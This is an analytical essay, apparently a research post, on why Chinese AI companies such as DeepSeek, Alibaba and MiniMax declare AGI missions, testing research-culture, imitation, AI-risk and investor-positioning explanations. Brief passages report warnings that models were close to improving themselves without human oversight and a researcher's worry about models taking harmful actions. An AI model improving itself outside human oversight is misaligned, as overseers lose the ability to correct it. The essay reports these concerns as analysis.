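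AGI fits the definition in one respect, because the idea of a thinking machine was old and public. The risk writers added a claim about its importance, arguing that it was possible, that it might come soon, and that whoever built it first could gain an overwhelming advantage. Stuart Russell, who helped start the International Dialogues, was still making part of this argument in 2026, when he testified in Musk's lawsuit that the first company to develop AGI "would have a very big advantage", as ABC News reported. Russell thinks this is a reason for care, but the same claim would also work well in a pitch to investors.

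In the West, the warnings demonstrably drew some people into funding or building AI. Musk invested in DeepMind after Hassabis frightened him, and Altman called superhuman AI the greatest threat to humanity and later proposed that he and Musk build it. Both were already interested in technology, and Altman in AI, but they give the danger as a reason for what they did.

If the missions descended from Western ideas about AI risk, the Chinese founders should at least talk about AGI as a decisive advantage, and mostly they don't. Liang's motives are curiosity and, later, commercial value. Yang thinks AGI will be as ordinary as electricity in 50 years, which is nearly the opposite of a decisive advantage. Tang's "summit" is a scientific achievement. A successful product and the models behind it drew their attention to AGI, so attention hazard at best explains how OpenAI began, and it reaches China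 only through OpenAI.

Western ideas about AI risk may explain more about recent Chinese talk of a race. ChinaTalk's debate cites Amodei's hope that the United States will beat China to AGI and lead a unipolar world. Amodei, a safety advocate, reached that hope partly by reasoning about how powerful and dangerous AGI will be. When the DeepSeek engineer Liu Shengyu compared Anthropic reaching AGI first to Hitler getting the atomic bomb, he accepted that the first AGI will be a decisive weapon and objected only to who would hold it. That looks like an attention hazard, but the comparison dates from September 2026, more than three years after Liang announced his mission.

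### Without the warnings

There is a good case that these missions would exist even if Yudkowsky, Bostrom and their allies had kept quiet. The technology came mostly from people who weren't worried. AlexNet, which Liang called the great shock for his field, was the work of Geoffrey Hinton and two students in Toronto, long before Hinton became known for his warnings about AI. Baidu, a Chinese company, noticed at once and offered the three of them $12 million in 2012. They held an auction instead, and Baidu stayed in until the end, losing to Google at $44 million. In 2017, researchers at Baidu's Californian laboratory published an early version of the scaling law, and Google invented the transformer. Someone would have combined these advances eventually, and the first impressive chatbot would have sent Chinese engineers in the same direction whether or not its makers worried about AI risk.

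The opposing case is that AGI was unpopular until allies of the AI risk writers funded it. Altman told Bloomberg that it was "impossible to overstate how nonmainstream AGI was in 2014", and that people were afraid to talk to him because he wanted to start an AGI effort, according to Fortune (2025). Google had the transformer, large language models and far more money than OpenAI, but it rushed out a chatbot only after ChatGPT's success. So the technology could exist for years without anyone building a company on it. Michael Nielsen, a physicist who writes about science, has argued that one of the biggest effects of concern about AI risk was to help create DeepMind and OpenAI and speed up the whole field. Alexander Berger, who then helped to run Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety work, reported this view without endorsing it.

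Nielsen's argument is strongest for OpenAI, whose founders both wrote about the danger while they were planning the company. It is weaker for DeepMind, where Yudkowsky made an introduction that someone else might have made. The argument concerns Western laboratories, so applying it to the Chinese founders adds another uncertain step. Suppose someone is 70 percent sure that OpenAI would not exist without the risk writers, and thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a particular founder would not have set up an AGI company without OpenAI. For that person, the chance that the warnings were necessary for the founder's mission by this route is only about 35 percent. The second figure should be higher for Yang, who says ChatGPT made his company possible, and lower for Tang, who already had the company and the ambition.

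Even if the missions didn't depend on the warnings, their timing probably did. Without OpenAI, large language models might have reached the public years later. By then, Tang might have had a stronger laboratory and Liang more chips, or American export controls might have left them with fewer chips. It is hard to know whether the delay would have made Chinese companies more or less ambitious.

Some of Yudkowsky's defenders say critics should compare the laboratories he helped inspire with what would have come in their place. They are glad that DeepMind and OpenAI led the field, because the founders of both at least thought about the danger, and AGI might otherwise have come from finance or from technology companies with no interest in safety. That is reasonable in the West, but DeepSeek did come from finance, and its founder has not yet said in public what he thinks the danger is.

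## Testing the explanations against other Chinese AI companies

Chinese technology companies all encountered ChatGPT at the same time, but only some responded by saying their purpose was AGI. A good explanation of why DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu have AGI missions should also explain why Baidu and Huawei don't.

Each explanation leads to a different expectation. If the missions grew from Chinese research culture, companies that came out of university laboratories should have declared them early, some before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. If the founders imitated OpenAI, the declarations should cluster in the months after that release. If Western ideas about AI risk inspired the missions, leaders who say they aim for AGI should also talk about its dangers. If the founders talk about AGI to position their companies, the talk should come close to fundraising, share listings or encouragement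 from officials.

### Alibaba and Tencent

In February 2025, Eddie Wu (Wu Yongming), the chief executive of the e-commerce and cloud-computing group Alibaba, told analysts that in AI the company's "first and foremost goal is to pursue AGI", according to Fortune (2025). In ChinaTalk's stronger translation, AGI is the ultimate goal of Alibaba as a whole. Wu's reason was commercial. He said AGI would be able to do more than 80 percent of what people can do, and that wages make up half of the world's GDP, so AGI would create the largest industry in the world. His argument holds only if customers pay roughly as much for machines' work as they now pay for people's. Seven months later, Wu compared AI's output to electricity, which is not priced like human labor.

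On the same day, he promised that Alibaba would spend more on cloud and AI infrastructure in the next three years than it had in the previous ten. Alibaba (2025) published a version of his remarks that includes this plan but never mentions AGI. That version may omit his answers to questions, since Alibaba Cloud reported that he called AGI the company's "primary objective".

Wu went further at Alibaba's cloud conference on 24 September 2025. He said AGI now looked inevitable and would only be a step towards artificial superintelligence (ASI). Geopolitechs' *Alibaba CEO* translates the speech in full. Wu said AI first learned from people, now acts on their behalf, and will eventually improve itself. For that, he said, it needs raw data from the physical world instead of people's summaries. He gave the example of a car company, which plans next year's model from surveys and meetings, and said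 an AI with all the data from the cars could design a much better one. He expected models to upgrade their own architectures until they crossed a "singularity", after which technology would advance faster than anyone can imagine.

The rest of the speech was about things Alibaba sells. Wu said large models would replace operating systems and run on "super AI clouds", of which the world might have only five or six. He repeated a plan to invest 380 billion yuan (about $52 billion) over three years, and said he expected Alibaba's data centres to use ten times as much energy in 2032 as in 2022.

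At Tencent, the owner of WeChat, the AGI declaration came from an employee, Yao Shunyu. Born in 1998, he studied at Tsinghua and Princeton and worked on AI agents at OpenAI before becoming Tencent's chief AI scientist. Yu Yuanfan (2026), in *Ex-OpenAI researcher makes first public appearance since joining Tencent*, quotes him saying in January that he had been busy building models and products. In June he said his personal goal was to establish a long-term AGI organisation in China, as NDTV reported from a CNBC translation, but that does not make AGI Tencent's mission. The rest of what he said was closer to a product plan. He recommended smaller models that perform basic tasks more consistently, according to Awesome Capital's *China may move toward U.S. path on AI as firms poach employees* (2026), a repost of the CNBC report.

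### MiniMax

MiniMax is the closest comparison to the three companies because it is also a start-up that trains its own large models. Its founder, Yan Junjie, earned a doctorate at the Chinese Academy of Sciences in 2015, did further research at Tsinghua, and spent about six years at the computer-vision company SenseTime, according to Tech Buzz China's *YAN Junjie (闫俊杰)* (2026). He raised about $30 million in early 2022, before ChatGPT was released, and targeted consumers from the start, according to Turing Post.

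MiniMax says it first shared its mission publicly two and a half years after its founding, which would be around the second half of 2024. The slogan was "Intelligence with Everyone", which the company called the only way to realise AGI. So MiniMax presented AGI as the result and widespread use as the method. Its founder, Yan Junjie, kept to this order. In a July 2025 speech (MiniMax, 2025), he said that AGI would become a reality, that no company would achieve it alone and that it must serve the many. In January 2026 he told Global Times that if anyone achieves AGI, it is bound to be infrastructure for all humanity. Yang Shasha's interview with him, *MiniMax稀宇科技创始人闫俊杰接受《环球时报》独家专访* ("MiniMax founder Yan Junjie gives Global Times an exclusive interview"), came out weeks after MiniMax listed in Hong Kong and the week after Yan spoke at a symposium held by Premier Li Qiang.

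His vice president, Mars Xue, has claimed more. In a talk published by a Shanghai university forum, Xue (2026) said that MiniMax had defined AGI "from day one" as an agent that can pass a generalised Turing test, one that covers images, video and sound as well as text. The company has worked on all of these for years, so the definition may be as old as Xue says, or MiniMax may have fitted it to its products later. Xue also said that MiniMax's mission was not to become a super-intelligent machine, and that he wanted everyone to share the benefits.

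### Leaders with other aims

ChinaTalk quotes Robin Li, the founder of Baidu, saying that the most powerful AI was still "far from AGI" and that nobody knew how to reach that level. He also predicted, probably in 2024, that AGI would not arrive before 2034. Kai-Fu Lee's company, 01.AI, had backed away from training foundation models by early 2025. Qian reports that Ren Zhengfei, the founder of the telecoms and chip company Huawei, believes China uses AI to solve practical problems while the United States pursues AGI to answer philosophical questions about human and superhuman existence.

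The table puts these leaders in order of date and adds Wang Huiwen and Lin Junyang, who led Alibaba's Qwen models.

| Leader | Stated aim | Date | Background | Money or official events nearby |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang Huiwen, Light Years Beyond | China's OpenAI | February 2023 | Co-founder of Meituan, no AI training | $50 million of his own, $230 million from investors |
| Kai-Fu Lee, 01.AI | A Chinese ChatGPT and productivity tools | 2023 | AI doctorate from Carnegie Mellon, former head of Google China | Launch of the company |
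| Robin Li, Baidu | No AGI aim; expects AGI in 2034 at the earliest | Probably 2024 | Computer scientist trained in the United States | None known |
| Yan Junjie, MiniMax | AI for everyone as the way to AGI | About late 2024, repeated July 2025 and January 2026 | AI doctorate from the Chinese Academy of Sciences | Hong Kong listing and premier's symposium, January 2026 |
| Eddie Wu, Alibaba | AGI, then ASI | February and September 2025 | Co-founder of Alibaba | Earnings call in February; $3.2 billion of notes a week before the September speech |
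| Lin Junyang, Alibaba | Let AGI develop as long as it serves human needs | January 2026 | Model researcher | None known |
| Ren Zhengfei, Huawei | Practical uses instead of AGI | Reported in 2026 | Civil engineer | None known; Huawei is unlisted |
| Yao Shunyu, Tencent | A long-term AGI organisation in China | June 2026 | Tsinghua, Princeton, OpenAI | Event co-organised by local authorities |

Of the ten companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu, six have a leader who names AGI as an aim, if Yao's personal goal and MiniMax's slogan count. The sample is tiny and not random. Dozens of other Chinese firms were training language models in 2023, and most never said anything about AGI that reached the English-language press. The table leaves them out, so it exaggerates how common the aim is. The cases also influence each other, as with Tang and Yang. The count of six against four is therefore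 very weak evidence, so the analysis below relies more on particular cases.

### Scoring the three origins

The research-culture explanation fits one company well. Zhipu is the only university spinoff among the ten, and its leader Tang was the first of these leaders to talk about AGI, in 2021. MiniMax would be a second early case if Xue is right that it pursued AGI from day one, since Yan says he was among the first doctoral students in China to focus on deep learning. But Xue made that claim in 2026, and MiniMax did not state its mission publicly until about 2024.

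Training in AI does not predict which leaders want AGI. Lee and Yang Zhilin earned their doctorates at the same university. Baidu had worked on neural networks for longer than most of these companies, yet its founder thought AGI was at least a decade away. Wu and Liang named AGI as their goal without the backing of an academic laboratory.

Imitation of OpenAI predicts the first cluster, the rush of early 2023 that produced DeepSeek and Moonshot, but it does not explain why Wang Huiwen, Lee and many others in that rush did not make AGI their mission.

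A simple theory of imitation also doesn't explain a later cluster of statements about AGI. Wu called AGI his main goal in February 2025, a month after DeepSeek's model shook the American stock market. According to Afra's *Alibaba Gets AGI-pilled*, Chinese technologists began to talk differently after DeepSeek. Large companies had avoided grand visions since late 2020, the article says, when regulators cancelled the stock-market listing of Alibaba's affiliate Ant after Jack Ma criticised them in a speech. Zhu Xiaohu, the investor in applications with whom Yang had disagreed, called AGI advocates delusional in 2024 but said in February 2025 that DeepSeek was almost making him believe in AGI.

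By then, DeepSeek may have been the company to copy, though Wu could also have believed in AGI for years and waited until it was safe to say so. OpenAI was still influential. Xue described progress in five levels that match OpenAI's scale step for step, and Yao had worked at OpenAI.

Western ideas about AI risk are the weakest explanation for these companies. Wu described machines that redesign themselves until they surpass people, and his only comment on living with them was that Alibaba was optimistic. The risk Yan worried about was monopoly, but he argued that none would form because different companies train models for different goals. Xue compared the coming change to a tsunami heading for people on a beach who haven't noticed it, then said this was why MiniMax was very excited. The day before Yao talked about an AGI organisation, Anthropic warned that models were close to improving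 themselves without human oversight.

The best exception is Lin. At the January 2026 AGI-Next summit, he said he worried less about models saying the wrong thing than about them doing it. His example, in Geopolitechs' *A Coversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models*, was a model throwing a bomb into a conference venue. He compared the task to raising a child, who needs values as well as abilities. But Lin had not declared an AGI mission, so he does not show fear and ambition going together. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), an account of conversations at a Shanghai conference in July, found that the risk of losing control of AI was largely absent from Chinese laboratories' priorities.

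Wu's speech offers some support for the attention-hazard version of the explanation. He mentions the self-improving machine and the singularity but not the danger. However, he leaves out the claim that would make these ideas a hazard, that whoever gets there first wins everything. He expects five or six cloud platforms to share the market.

### The positioning view

The argument for positioning is that a company can declare an AGI mission without spending anything, and doing so can greatly raise its value. Jordan Schneider, who edits ChinaTalk, made this argument about Wu in his preface to Afra's essay. Alibaba's shares had jumped on its cloud growth and spending plan, and although Schneider thought Wu sounded sincere, he thought the jump probably explained the new story better than anything else. The valuations of Nvidia, OpenAI and Oracle had shown that investors would pay for a share in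 AI's largest possible gains, so Alibaba's leaders had a strong financial incentive to present it as China's greatest believer in AGI.

The timing fits, since Alibaba (2025) announced a week before the speech that it had finished selling about $3.2 billion of convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. The notes pay no interest, so buyers profit mainly if the share price rises. Those buyers had already paid by the time Wu spoke, but Alibaba planned to invest much more than $3.2 billion and would want to raise money again.

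MiniMax's timing fits too. Yan spoke to Global Times just after a listing that had reportedly raised $600 million, and by the end of May the company was preparing to sell shares on the mainland as well. China Daily's *MiniMax prepares for A-share launch* (2026) noted that Zhipu was doing the same, and attributed both plans to the rising cost of computing power, training and expansion abroad.

Officials are the other audience. Qian writes that state-backed laboratories creatively interpret the government's AI+ programme, which promotes AI in ordinary industries, to justify research aimed at AGI. Academics publish reports on what AGI could do for manufacturing and public data. These people want AGI and describe it as useful to get support, so with officials the positioning is often the opposite of what sceptics assume.

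The term "AGI" also appeals to people who have no view on machine minds. In *Inside China's Giant AGI Wiki*, Qian studied "Way to AGI", an online collection of guides that had attracted more than 2 million visitors. Among hundreds of documents, she found two that discussed AGI as a concept. Many of the others taught beginners to build and sell simple chatbots. Shanghai has an AGI Bar that advertises itself as all about bubbles. Using the Latin letters "AGI" is therefore weaker evidence of what a speaker means when he is selling a course or a drink than when he is explaining a research plan.

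Positioning fits the table's entries for Alibaba and MiniMax in 2025 and 2026 well, but it has two weaknesses. First, companies that train large models need money almost all the time, so nearly any statement they make will fall within a few months of a funding round or a listing, which makes the prediction hard to disprove. Second, many leaders raised money without claiming an AGI mission, as Wang did. Li had shareholders to please for the whole period and told them AGI was far away. A defender of the positioning view could answer that Li was protecting a business built on applications, but a theory that explains both enthusiasm and scepticism by self-interest cannot predict which a leader will choose.

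The explanation does worst on the founding of DeepSeek. High-Flyer announced its plan about two weeks before the Politburo first used *tongyong rengong zhineng* in a published summary, so it wasn't responding to that signal. Liang's research-first account of the plan also put off the investors he was talking to. Ren comes closest to supporting the explanation, since he has no outside shareholders to impress and no interest in AGI. But one man's opinion is weak evidence, and Huawei's business of selling equipment would explain his lack of interest equally well.

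### Qian's reply

Qian accepts that Chinese AI leaders have mixed reasons for talking about AGI, but argues that founders, academics and scientists close to the state have converged on the embodied path, and that this goes beyond coordinated messaging. Zhang Peng and Wu both explain how AI would learn from the physical world, which they wouldn't need to do if they only wanted to please investors. Wang Zhongyuan, BAAI's director, says that interacting with people in the physical world is the key ability for AGI, and Zhou Bowen, who directs a state-backed laboratory in Shanghai, places that kind of learning at the final stage. BAAI predicted that in 2026 models that anticipate the next state of the world, not just the next word, would become the main path.

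This is a good answer to the claim that the talk is empty. People who disagree about so much else, and who answer to different audiences, are unlikely to have settled on the same technical plan for show. But agreement can have causes besides conviction, including the chip shortage and the state's interest in robots, as Qian acknowledges. These people also meet and read one another's work.

Her argument fits the three companies less well than the field as a whole, since none of their founders began with the embodied path. So the agreement is best treated as evidence that Wu's and Zhang's ideas have some merit. It can't show that the founders would have chosen AGI without investors to attract, because a technical plan they sincerely believe in can also help them raise money.

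### What leaders' words show about a race

Analysts who disagree over whether China is racing the United States to AGI have relied heavily on quotations of this kind. In ChinaTalk's early 2025 debate, the Believer cited Liang, Tang, Yang, Wu and Yan, who had compared the road to AGI to the Long March, the Communist army's retreat across China in the 1930s. The Skeptic cited Li and Lee in response. ChinaTalk sided with the Skeptic, mainly because of government policy and the small sums involved, and said that founders dreamed of AGI while policymakers preferred practical results.

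That September, The Wire China's *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* contrasted China's long-term development goals with Silicon Valley's pursuit of superintelligence. In 2026 The Wire China published nearly the opposite argument. It said that Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Zhipu's GLM 5.2 had shocked people who thought Chinese laboratories weren't focused on the frontier. It blamed analysts who had inferred the companies' aims from the government's, treating Beijing's interest in deploying AI as a sign that China was not "AGI-pilled" (slang for believing that transformative AI is close).

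In her 2026 article, Qian argues that mentions of AGI in corporate speeches are a poor measure of how determined China is to build the most capable systems, because Chinese laboratories do similar work to American ones without using American terms for it. Her main company example is MiniMax. Its Chinese peers regard it as purely commercial, yet in February 2026 it said that AI was writing 80 percent of its newly committed code. Qian compares this to the early stages of recursive self-improvement, though she says MiniMax didn't describe it that way.

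In fact MiniMax had come fairly close. Yan said in July 2025 that AI supported or produced more than 70 percent of the company's code, and that better models in turn help it build better models. In January 2026 he told Global Times that the next breakthrough would depend on whether AI could do the work of an AI researcher. Xue later spoke of a "self-recursive effect" and said that coding had crossed the threshold at the end of 2025. Qian is right that analysts learn more from the technical work than from the slogans, but MiniMax had also made these claims in speeches that few people outside China follow. Qian herself missed Yang's statement that AGI was the only meaningful thing to do. At least a year after he made it, she called Zhipu the only Chinese AI start-up besides DeepSeek that openly claimed an interest in AGI, in *Inside China's Giant AGI Wiki*.

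Analysts can also find the right quotation and misunderstand it. Graylin, who went to the Shanghai conference, reports that Chinese laboratories generally define AGI as AI "smart enough to do human work" and treat it as one long-term goal among several. Americans who think of AGI as a single decisive event may therefore hear a bigger claim than the speaker intended. Graylin's description fits Wu, who talks about wages, and Liang, whose test is whether a model can do an office worker's job, but not Tang, who wants a machine that could come up with the theory of relativity.
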